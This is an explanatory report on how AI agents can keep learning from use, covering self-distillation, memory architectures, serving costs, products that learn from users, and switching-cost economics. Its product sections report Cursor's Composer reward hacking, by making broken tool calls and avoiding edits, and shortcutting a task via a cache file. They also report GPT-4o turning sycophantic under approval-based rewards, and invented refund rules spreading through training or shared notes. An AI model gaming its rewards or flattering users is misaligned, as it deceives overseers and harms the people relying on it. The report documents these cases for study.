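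Teaching the adapter what is in the handbook is the difficult part. One correction can be enough for a note to work, but an adapter needs a set of examples, a training run and a test of the result. Adapters are good at teaching a tone, an output format or a narrow task, but Transformer reports that they can't handle larger changes of skill. The customer's model may also forget things while the adapter is attached, as the medical-exam experiment showed. The supplier has to retrain the adapter when it replaces the base model, whereas the retailer's notes carry over.

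### Retraining on usage

A developer can instead collect sessions from many customers, train the shared model on them and release the result to everyone. The developer mixes in old training data to limit forgetting. Serving the model costs no more than before because there is still only one set of weights.

This works best for lessons that come up often. Patel points out that the products that have learned this way so far learn the same thing from all their users. Cursor's autocomplete, for example, learns from over 400 million requests a day. The retailer's rule about sofas comes up too rarely and is too specific to one business to suit this method. The retailer's agent might not learn it, or a competitor's agent might learn it too. Retraining can also erode safety behaviour.

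The developer also has to decide how to turn a session into a change in the weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict each token of an example answer. This requires good examples, and Patel objects that a model trained this way on its own sessions would mostly learn to recite transcripts. Reinforcement learning focuses the update on what affects the result, but somebody has to score the results, and a single score for an hour's work gives little indication of which steps were good.

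### On-policy self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation needs neither a score nor a perfect answer to copy. It starts from the observation that a model which has just been corrected behaves better than the same model without the correction, and it trains the second to behave like the first. For the retailer, it would work like this:

1. After Monday's session, the developer saves the context c, including the manager's correction about damaged sofas.
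2. It gives one copy of the model a customer's question x together with c. This copy is the teacher. Another copy, the student, gets only x.
3. The student writes an answer y. "On-policy" means that training uses the student's own answers, including its mistakes.
4. The teacher goes through the student's answer. At each token it computes the probabilities that it would have given to every possible next token.
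5. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
6. After many such answers, the developer removes c and tests whether the student still gives the corrected answer.

Write y<ₜ for the part of the answer before token t. Training minimises

E over y ~ student(·|x) of Σₜ KL( student(·|x, y<ₜ) ‖ teacher(·|x, c, y<ₜ) ).

E means the average over answers that the student generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p(v) × log(p(v)/q(v)) over every possible token v. Suppose the answer has reached "We" and the only possible next tokens are "cannot" and "can". The student gives "cannot" 90 percent and "can" 10 percent, while the teacher, having read the correction, gives them 5 and 95. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4. If both copies give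 the same probabilities to the tokens in the shopper's name, the divergence is zero, so training on those tokens doesn't push the student to write names differently.

The method needs no external reward because the difference between the two copies acts as one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that minimising the loss is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward

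log teacher(y|x, c) − log student(y|x).

An answer scores well if the correction made it more likely. This is useful only if reading the correction improves the model's answers. The researchers checked this on a task that requires a model to choose the right software tool. The model solved 42 percent of cases alone and all of them when given a demonstration. With the demonstration, its probabilities also stayed closer to the original model's than a fine-tuned copy's did.

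Because there is no external reward, the method also has no check on whether the lesson is true. If c contains a refund rule that a shopper invented, and the teacher follows it, training will pass the rule on to the student. The developer therefore has to decide which sessions to trust before training starts.

#### How well it works

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened too recently for the model to know about them. On the main test, it answered 89 percent of questions fully correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80 percent after supervised fine-tuning and only 9 percent after training directly on the articles, without questions. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98 percent after self-distillation and 80 percent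 after supervised fine-tuning. In another experiment, the model learned three skills in sequence. It kept the earlier skills under self-distillation but quickly lost them under supervised fine-tuning.

The student forgets less because it trains on answers it already tends to give. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation that models reasoning as paths through a graph. In this model, fine-tuning forces the student onto the teacher's path and can drive the probability of conflicting older paths towards zero, while hints change a much smaller part of the graph. Shenfeld and colleagues still found some loss of earlier abilities.

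Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student model has to write answers during training. It also depends on how well the model learns from context. Compared with fine-tuning, it did worse on a model with 3 billion weights, four points better on one with 7 billion, and seven points better on one with 14 billion. If the trend continues, self-distillation will suit the largest developers best. Student models sometimes picked up odd habits, such as beginning "Based on the text" when there was no text. Ignoring the first few tokens in training mostly fixed this.

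Unlike reinforcement learning from outcomes, self-distillation gives feedback on every token. It also needs only one answer per question, while many reinforcement-learning methods generate a group of answers and compare their scores. However, reinforcement learning can discover a strategy that nobody has written down, while a student in self-distillation can learn only what the context taught its teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues see the two methods as complementary and suggest using self-distillation first. Patel mentions another weakness of self-distillation, which is that once the student makes a mistake, the teacher is giving feedback on the rest of an answer it would never have written. He thinks developers can fix this by having the teacher rewrite the answer from that point.

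#### Where it fails

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. They trained five models that reason at length before answering, using a teacher that was given full solutions to maths problems. All five then did worse on competition maths. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2 to 30.8 percent, a relative loss of 17 percent, while another model lost less than a point.

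The likely reason is that a teacher that has read the solution rarely hesitates. It gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student learns to use them less. But the student doesn't have the solution, and those words often begin the step where it notices a mistake. The damage was greatest when the models were allowed to write long answers. It was milder when the teacher saw only the final answer, and one model showed no damage on average when trained with its reasoning switched off.

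Shenfeld and colleagues had obtained the opposite result with a reasoning model on medical questions, where accuracy rose from 31.2 to 43.7 percent. Their model may have had more to learn about medicine than Kaur's models had about maths, and this gain would outweigh the loss of some hesitation. The two groups also updated their teachers differently, so the comparison can't establish why the results differed. A developer should check performance on long, difficult tasks after each update, even if the model learned the new lesson well.

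Researchers are now adjusting how much the student takes from the teacher. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the original method treats the teacher as the complete solution at every token, and proposes moving the student only part of the way toward the teacher. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) warns that a context that increases disagreement between teacher and student doesn't necessarily produce a better update.

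Patel has also suggested a more speculative method, which he calls dreaming. The model would build a simulation of its workplace and practise there, so that it could learn more from a little real experience. He cites EfficientZero, a game-playing system that could probably beat a novice human after two hours with a new Atari game, because it played many imagined games for each real step. A retailer's customers would be much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

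### Memory that updates during use

All these methods separate learning from answering, but Google researchers have proposed architectures that combine the two. *Titans* (2025) joins an attention mechanism that covers only a limited stretch of recent text, a small memory network whose weights change in response to surprising input, and a part that holds fixed knowledge about the task.

For each piece of input, the model computes a key and a value, and the memory network M tries to predict the value from the key. Its error ℓ is the measure of surprise. The update is

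Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − λₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which changing the memory's weights would increase the error fastest, so the update moves the weights in the opposite direction, by an amount that λ controls. The term with η carries over some of the previous surprise, because the text just after a surprising event may matter too. The term with α makes old memories fade. During ordinary training, before release, the model learns how to set λ, η and α for each input. In one version, the model retrieves from this memory before it processes the next stretch of text and adds the result to its context.

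The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. It was about as good as comparable models on ordinary language tests and better on very long inputs. After fine-tuning, it answered over 90 percent of questions that required combining facts scattered through a million tokens. The memory stays the same size however much the model reads. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that other researchers had trouble reproducing the results because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

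*Nested Learning* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the idea to most of the network. An ordinary model's context changes with every token, while its weights stay fixed after release. Their model, Hope, adds blocks that update at speeds in between. The faster blocks pick up new material, and the slower ones help preserve older knowledge. Hope can also adjust its own update rules.

The largest Hope model built from scratch had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. It beat standard models on general language tests but was worse at recalling details from short texts. The researchers also rebuilt an existing Llama model of 8 billion weights with blocks of different speeds. In one test, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in the context. An ordinary model lost most of the first language when it learned the second, and adding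 three levels of memory prevented almost all of this loss.

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning was not new and that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". People still have to prepare the data for it, and when several systems learn at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. In his view, a system that learned like a person would find its own training material in new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. The tests of Hope did not measure whether it could acquire skills in a real workplace. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said he doubted his results were enough for continual learning.

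Liu's criticism seems right about on-the-job learning. Remembering a fact from a million tokens ago is useful, but most of these experiments test one long input, so they are more like tests of long context than tests of learning over months of work. To keep a lesson, the supplier would also have to save the changed weights for each user at the end of the session.

Related designs continue to appear. NVIDIA describes a simpler one that prepares the model's weights in advance so that it can continue ordinary next-token training on whatever it is reading. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies the Titans memory to agents that learn from recorded behaviour. A broader comparison from July 2026 included an 8-billion-weight model whose weights update for each input.

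### When changing the weights is worth it

That comparison, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), tested eight methods, mainly on one model, Qwen3-8B. Two rewrote the model's instructions or a written playbook, four changed all its weights, and two used compressed context or temporary weight changes. The researchers ran each method through a series of stages, measured what the model gained and lost, and found that no method was best in every case.

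| What changed between stages | What did well | What did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The task: using tools, then financial questions, then biology | Self-distillation finished all three at or above its starting level | Rewritten instructions gained almost 40 points on finance, then lost nearly all of it |
| Facts in Wikipedia, in four snapshots covering about ten weeks | Reinforcement learning picked up changes without harming stable facts | Self-distillation damaged facts that had not changed |
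| Company filings from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | Self-distillation improved on later years | Reinforcement learning got worse, probably because the rewards were noisy |

In a fourth test, agents carried out chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. Storing lessons helped, whether in notes or in weights. A playbook raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32 to 47 percent, and fine-tuning on a stronger agent's work raised Qwen3-8B from zero to 40 percent. Almost all attempts at ten-step chains failed.

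The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most of these situations. Their comparison left out ordinary retrieval, which weakens it as evidence against written memory. A method that keeps rewriting one set of instructions can delete the advice on finance to make room for biology, while a searchable store can keep both. The self-distillation results also need careful interpretation. The teacher was the model from the previous stage and, unlike Shenfeld's teacher, did not have the new material in its context, so it pulled the student back towards old beliefs.

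Shenfeld and colleagues compared weight changes with retrieval on the questions about natural disasters. A model that always received the correct article got 91 percent fully right, against 89 percent for one trained by self-distillation. On the indirect questions, the scores were 100 and 98 percent. Real searches sometimes return the wrong article, so training could do better in practice. But there is little reason to change the weights for facts that someone can write down and a search can find. Changing them makes more sense when the lesson is a skill, such as judging which financial figures matter, and there are enough examples to teach it.

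### Why separate weights cost more to serve

Even if training works, the developer has to serve the result. Users in a batch share the cost of reading the weights, but the chips have to read each user's context memory separately, as Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, explained in a lecture for Patel. If W is the size of the weights, B the number of users in the batch and C the context memory per user, the chips read

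W/B + C

for each user's token. With separate weights for every user, the amount becomes W + C.

With the Llama figures, a batch of 64 users and a context of 8,000 tokens each, the difference is large.

| Arrangement | Data read per user for each token |
|---|---|
| Shared weights | 2.2 + 2.6 = 4.8 GB |
| Shared weights and a private adapter | 4.9 GB |
| Shared weights and 128,000 tokens of context | 2.2 + 41.9 = 44.1 GB |
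| Separate full weights for each user | 140 + 2.6 = 142.6 GB |

Separate weights require about 30 times as much reading as shared ones, while a private adapter adds only 2 percent. Keeping 64 full copies ready would take about 9 terabytes of memory. These figures exclude computation and the work of matching adapters to requests, so real prices will differ. Titans would fall in between, because the server must store a separate memory network for each user and an equally large running record of surprise. Hope would be more expensive because almost all its weights can change.

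The extra cost of a private copy of the whole model depends on how many conversations the customer has running at once. A bank with 64 can fill a batch by itself, so it pays little extra per answer. A retailer with three would pay about ten times the shared rate. Large companies are therefore most likely to get full customer-specific weights first, and smaller ones will probably get adapters or notes.

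| Constraint | Option it favours |
|---|---|
| The lesson has to work immediately | Longer context or a written note |
| The fact may change, or someone may ask for its deletion | Written memory |
| The supplier replaces the base model every few months | Written memory |
| One customer needs a narrow skill, and has many examples of it | An adapter |
| Nearly all customers need the same skill | Periodic shared retraining |
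| A program can score the result | Reinforcement learning from outcomes |
| Nobody can score the result, but corrections are reliable | Self-distillation, into an adapter or the shared weights |
| The input is extremely long and memory is limited | A Titans-style memory, if it works at larger scale |

Developers can combine these options, and starting with notes makes a later move to weight updates easier. A supplier whose agents save corrections and explanations is collecting the context that a self-distillation teacher needs. If the supplier has permission, it can use those notes to train an adapter without asking the retailer's manager to do anything new.

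## What happened in products that already learn from their users

A supplier that wants to train on its customers' corrections can study a few products that already do something similar. Cursor, a coding-software company, has published the most detail, describing two models that it retrains on what its users do. OpenAI has explained how an update trained partly on users' ratings went wrong. Several other products advertised as learning from experience either rewrite notes or train only when a customer requests it.

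### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code as she types. She can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion or ignore it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that wrong suggestions are distracting, and that sometimes no model could know what she will do next, in which case it is better to show nothing.

A developer could train a second model to predict whether the user will accept a suggestion and hide the unpromising ones. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had a filter of this kind in 2022. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it used reinforcement learning. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

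0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises the reward will make no suggestion below that point. Cursor can change the threshold by changing the two numbers. The real reward also depends on the length of a suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

The training then follows the gradient

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ],

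where θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the user's code, a for what the model does, π for the probability the model gives to doing it, and R for the reward. Each step makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The average E covers actions that the current model takes, so after an update the old data no longer fits. Cursor has to release the new version to see how users respond to it. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

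Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so Tab had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. Cursor first trained it on simulated coding tasks. A simulation can reproduce the computer quite well, but it is much harder to reproduce the person giving instructions and reacting to the results. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had added training on real sessions:

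1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the work of the current checkpoint.
2. The company collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. A training program uses the rewards to adjust all of Composer's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant losses of ability.
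5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and begins collecting again.

One round takes about five hours, which keeps the data close to what the current model would do, as with Tab. Users' reactions are noisy, so each update needs a very large batch, and a company with little traffic couldn't collect one in that time.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The test covered Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

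| Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time (latency) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. The gains in quality are small, and some of the drop in complaints could be due to the shorter wait. Kept edits are also an imperfect sign of good work. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, a talk at an investor's event, Arjun Karanam of the start-up Trajectory says that people using coding agents tend to accept everything, then discover five commits (saved sets of changes) later that something broke. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which may be too early for users to have noticed such problems.

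Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result. It is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would replace the shared update with customer-specific ones.

Cursor still trains its models mainly on sources other than real use. *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits that model's improvement to more training, harder simulated environments and new methods. Composer 2.5 was trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. One of the new methods resembles self-distillation. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor gives the teacher copy a list of the available tools at that point, then trains the student on that turn only. The announcement does not mention the five-hour loop, so it is unclear whether Composer 2.5 learns that way. Cursor, which SpaceX has since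 bought, is also training a much larger model with SpaceXAI.

### How Composer exploited its rewards

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the job. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from real use.

The simpler case involved broken tool calls. Composer reads files and runs commands by writing short instructions to other programs, and sometimes an instruction is invalid. Cursor originally discarded sessions with broken calls from the training data, so they never counted against the model. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20 percent chance of completing a difficult task. A real attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores nothing. Training makes the failed attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, other actions become more likely. Composer began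 to make broken calls on tasks it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company noticed the problem.

The other case was subtler because it involved clarifying questions, which Cursor wants Composer to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits. A risky edit could lose reward, while asking a question postponed the edit without a penalty. Under this reward, asking never became worse than editing, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. Cursor did not publish the new formula.

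Tab's reward had a similar structure, since showing nothing also earned zero. Tab was meant to learn to hold back, because nobody had asked for a suggestion. A Composer user has asked for work, so an agent that keeps avoiding it is useless. A company therefore can't assume a reward is safe to reuse just because it worked in a similar product.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught when a model learns from real users. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but a real user notices that the job isn't done, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. The argument has some merit, but Cursor also caught cheating in Composer 2.5's simulated tasks, using monitoring tools and without any user complaints. In one task, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and recovered part of it from a leftover cache file. The argument also depends on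 users disliking the behaviour the reward encouraged, and in OpenAI's case, many of the users who tried the new model liked it.

### GPT-4o and learning from approval

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

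OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company had also changed how the model handled memory and given it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

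An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. A user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 for expected approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main reward counts, honesty wins. If approval makes up 40 percent of the total, the honest answer gets

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68,

and the flattering one gets

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72.

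Training will now favour flattery, although the main reward still ranks the two answers correctly. OpenAI did not publish its actual weightings.

Before the release, the company had put the update through several kinds of test:

- Standard test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used its tests of other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to follow progress than to block a release.
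- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. When the quantitative results conflicted with the testers' unease, the company relied on the quantitative results, which it later called the wrong decision.

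By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The problem had taken about two days to become clear, and in that time a loop like Composer's could have shipped nine more checkpoints.

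The A/B test failed as a safeguard because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, which overlap heavily with the approval that training had just rewarded. If people prefer flattery, a reward based on approval will train the model to flatter, and a test based on approval will count the flattery as an improvement. Running the test on more users would only have measured approval more precisely. OpenAI needed a check that did not depend on whether users were pleased, and the testers had supplied a rough one.

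Ratings also come too early to reflect a response's long-term effects. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may give a high rating to a response that calls their business plan brilliant, then regret it a year later.

The episode does not prove that the buttons alone caused the change. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one component at a time. It still considers thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean that something went wrong. Approval seems safest as one signal among several, with a separate test for the kinds of bad answers that people are known to like.

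Shoppers at the furniture retailer would give a thumbs-up to a support agent that granted every refund, and their ratings would not reflect what the refunds cost the retailer. Karanam prefers to learn from how people correct an agent, such as by editing its work, undoing it or trying again. A thumbs-down or an abandoned session shows only that something went wrong, while a manager's correction also shows what the agent should have done.

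OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it concluded that no launch is small.

### Weekly updates from Trajectory

Trajectory, Karanam's company, sells continual learning to businesses that build AI products. Its early customers include Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop* reports that Trajectory raised $15 million at its launch, retrains models weekly, and aims to update them every hour or after every interaction.

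The system records an agent's work, along with users' edits, repeated requests and corrections. Customers choose which data enters training, and each update must pass their tests and get their approval before release, according to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*. Customers usually need a model with openly available weights, since they can't retrain one whose weights another company keeps private.

Trajectory keeps individual users' preferences in the model's context, along with facts such as a company's departure from the stock exchange. It trains the model on problems that affect everyone, such as a tool the model keeps using incorrectly.

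Ronak Malde, the chief executive, calls the current method "pseudo-continual learning" in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026), a write-up of his talk. Data arrives continuously, but the company trains on it in batches and then uploads the new model. Samuel Denton of Applied Compute, which does similar work, treats continual learning as a matter of degree in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026). A business can train once on a batch of past sessions, repeat the process every day, or update the model after each request and use the new weights for the next one. Trajectory's weekly cycle is a slower version of the daily one. Composer's cycle is faster, but Cursor still tests a batch of changes before release. A system that updated between requests would have little time for such testing.

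Malde's experiments suggest that faster infrastructure will not be enough. Trajectory uses on-policy self-distillation, and training became unstable with a 120-billion-parameter model and tasks of 50 to 100 tool calls. Accuracy fluctuated, tool calls went wrong, and the model began to overuse words such as "wait" and "but". In the maths experiments by Kaur and colleagues, self-distillation had made models hesitate less. Task length may explain the difference. In a long task, the student drifts from the route the teacher would take, and the teacher pushes it to change direction at every step, so it learns to keep reconsidering.

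Trajectory now varies how much each step counts in training according to how much the student and teacher disagree. It also removes answers from the teacher's hints. If a user can't log in because a security token has expired, the hint is to search the logs. It leaves out the cause because a student trained on the full answer might learn to skip the search. Malde says that with these changes the 120-billion-weight model beat ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of long office tasks, but he gave no scores and said a complete solution was still far away.

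### Anthropic's "dreaming"

Anthropic announced a feature called dreaming at its developer conference on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The feature tidies an agent's notes, which is much simpler than what Patel had called dreaming, where a model practises in a simulation of its workplace.

Agents save notes while they work, and over many sessions the notes accumulate duplicates and contradictions. A developer can start a process called a "dream" by selecting one memory store and up to 100 past sessions. A Claude model reads the store and the sessions, then writes a new store that merges repeated entries, replaces outdated ones and adds patterns the model has found. This takes from a few minutes to a few hours. The original store is unchanged, so the developer can compare the two before deciding whether to keep the new one.

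According to Anthropic's documentation page *Dreams*, a dream produces only another memory store, which the developer attaches to later sessions. The page describes no change to the model's weights and nothing that would need one, though it doesn't explicitly rule this out. Dreaming is therefore written memory. It is also easy to undo, because every change to a memory creates a permanent version that the developer can return to, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*.

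A dream can carry lessons from one agent to others, including a team's shared preferences. Developers can review the changes or let dreaming update the memory automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). If the furniture retailer chose automatic updates, a refund rule that one shopper invented could end up in the notes of every agent that used the memory store. To correct one line, the manager would have to edit the note directly, because instructions to a dream guide the overall summary and usually don't affect a particular sentence.

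The only published result comes from Harvey, where completion rates rose about sixfold in the company's own tests. A rise that large means Harvey's agents were completing at most about 17 percent of the test tasks beforehand. The lessons included workarounds for problems with file types and particular tools. Notes can evidently make a large difference when a few obstacles keep stopping an agent, but most jobs will have less room for improvement. Harvey is also a Trajectory customer, so it is trying both notes and weight changes.

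### Models that customers train themselves

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, launched Nova Forge in December 2025. The service lets a business train its own version of Amazon's Nova models for a reported $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025).

AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* argues that fine-tuning a finished model comes too late to teach it a specialised field, and that further training on a company's data alone causes forgetting. Nova Forge customers can start from a checkpoint that Amazon saved earlier in training. They mix their own data with Amazon's throughout, which is meant to preserve general abilities and safety behaviour. They can also use reinforcement learning with their own rewards, such as scores from a program that evaluates molecule designs. Amazon hosts the finished model privately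 on its servers.

This updates the model for one customer, but the model does not learn continually from its work. Someone at the customer has to choose the data and start a training run, and the weights stay fixed afterwards. A customer could come close to Trajectory's arrangement by collecting corrections as it uses the finished model and training again every month.

| Product | Kind of learning | When it changes | Who gets the change |
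|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Periodic shared update | About every two hours, as of September 2025 | All Tab users |
| Cursor Composer | Periodic shared update | As often as every five hours, as of March 2026 | Users who get Composer through Auto |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Periodic shared update | Five major updates in its first year | All users of the model |
| Trajectory | Customer-specific update, with some lessons in written memory | Weekly | One business, and everyone who uses its product |
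| Anthropic's dreaming | Written memory | When a developer runs a dream or schedules one | Every session that uses the new store |
| Nova Forge | Customer-specific update | When the customer orders training | One business |

Trajectory's place in the table depends on whether the customer is taken to be Harvey or a law firm that uses Harvey. Trajectory makes an update for one customer, Harvey, but for the law firm it may be a shared update, learned partly from other firms' work. The firm would have to ask Harvey whose sessions went into it.

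None of these products updates its weights between one request and the next. OpenAI, a frontier developer, has released GPT-4o weights trained partly on user ratings, but as an occasional update rather than a continuous loop. It is unclear whether any frontier developer released weight updates learned from use between October and December 2026. Amazon released a new coding model, Ergo, in December, and ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reports that customers can tune it themselves, which is again training that a customer has to order.

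## Estimating what a developer gains by learning from customers

A supplier that trains its agent on customers' corrections can gain in two ways. First, some lessons improve the agent for every retailer, which gives the supplier a better product to offer new customers. This is the basis of a data flywheel, a loop in which use yields data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more use. Second, lessons that help only the retailer who taught them give that retailer a reason to stay, because they create a switching cost, meaning whatever a customer loses or must spend when it moves to another supplier.

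### The economics of learning from customers

Hagiu and Wright (2020) modelled both gains in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. In their model, an incumbent I and an entrant E compete on price in every period, forever. Supplier i's product is worth sᵢ to a customer without any learning. Learning adds fᵢ(N) after the supplier has served the market for N periods, and fᵢ(N) rises with N until it reaches a limit. Both suppliers have the same costs, and everyone knows both learning curves. Customers are all alike, so the supplier with the better offer serves the whole market.

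Write Lᵢ for the average value that learning would add if supplier i served everyone from now on, with each period counting δ times as much as the one before:

Lᵢ = (1 − δ) [ fᵢ(Nᵢ) + δfᵢ(Nᵢ + 1) + δ²fᵢ(Nᵢ + 2) + … ].

The entrant wins if

s_E − s_I ≥ L_I − L_E,

and whoever wins once keeps winning, because each period of service adds to its lead.

Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can, which adds 10, while the entrant has learned nothing yet but would reach 12 after one period. With δ = 0.9, L_I is 10 and L_E is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. If the products are otherwise equal, the entrant wins despite starting with no data, because its better way of learning lets it sell at a low price at first and recover the money later.

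The condition for winning is the same whether suppliers learn across users or separately for each one, but the winner earns more when it learns across users. When learning is separate, a customer who expects to be tied to one supplier benefits from keeping the other as a credible alternative, so the winner has to offer her a better price. A developer therefore gains more from shared updates than from customer-specific ones, if it is allowed to use the data. Hagiu and Wright write in *Is knowledge power?*, a shorter article for a business audience, that combining the two gives the strongest position.

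Customers may get little of the benefit. In the model, the winner keeps the value of everything it learns from then on, because it can raise its price until the loser's offer is equally attractive. Real customers can bargain and usually have more than two suppliers to choose from, so they should get more of the benefit than the model predicts.

### How much better a rival must be

The furniture retailer can estimate its own switching cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its support agent is worth $10,000 a month before it learns anything. After n months of learning about this retailer, the agent is worth an extra

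a(1 − e^(−n/k)),

where a is the most that learning can add, here $3,000 a month, and k sets the speed. With k at 6 months, the agent gains 63 percent of the possible improvement in the first half-year. A rival charges the same price and learns equally fast, but starts from nothing. To match the present agent on the day of the switch, the rival's agent must be better by the amounts in the first column of figures.

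| Month of the switch | Nothing carries over | Notes carry over 70% of the gain | The retailer owns its adapter, and the rival runs the same base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $461 a month (5% better) | $138 | $0 |
| 6 | $1,896 a month (19% better) | $569 | $0 |
| 18 | $2,851 a month (29% better) | $855 | $0 |

The figures leave out the work of moving. They also overstate the barrier for a retailer that looks ahead, because the rival's agent will learn too. After t months with the new supplier, the gap has shrunk to e^(−t/k) of its original size. Over a contract of T months, the retailer loses a total of

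ak(1 − e^(−n/k))(1 − e^(−T/k)).

For a two-year contract starting at month 18, this comes to about $16,800, or $700 a month, compared with $113 a month at month 1 and $465 at month 6. An agent that is permanently 7 percent better would be worth the switch, although it would seem worse than the old one for several months. The rival could also win the account with an equally good agent and a discount of $16,800.

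Portable notes that preserve 70 percent of the gain reduce all these amounts by 70 percent. An adapter is less dependable. If the rival uses a different base model, the amounts in the first column apply again, unless the retailer kept the examples the rival could use to train a new adapter.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of research on switching costs, covers markets where buyers purchase repeatedly, often under contracts that leave future prices open. Suppliers compete hard for a new customer, even selling at a loss, and charge more once leaving has become expensive. Here, the supplier could charge up to $700 a month more than an equally good rival at month 18 without losing a retailer that plans two years ahead. In the simplest models, the early discounts fully compensate for the later prices, but Farrell and Klemperer think switching costs are more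 likely to raise prices overall. The retailer should therefore negotiate limits on future prices, and the right to export its notes, before the agent has learned anything.

None of this helps the supplier win a second retailer. But if shared lessons add $500 a month to the value of every customer's agent, a rival without them is also $500 a month behind on each new account, and portable notes can't remove that part of the gap.

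### Whether the flywheel has worked for language models

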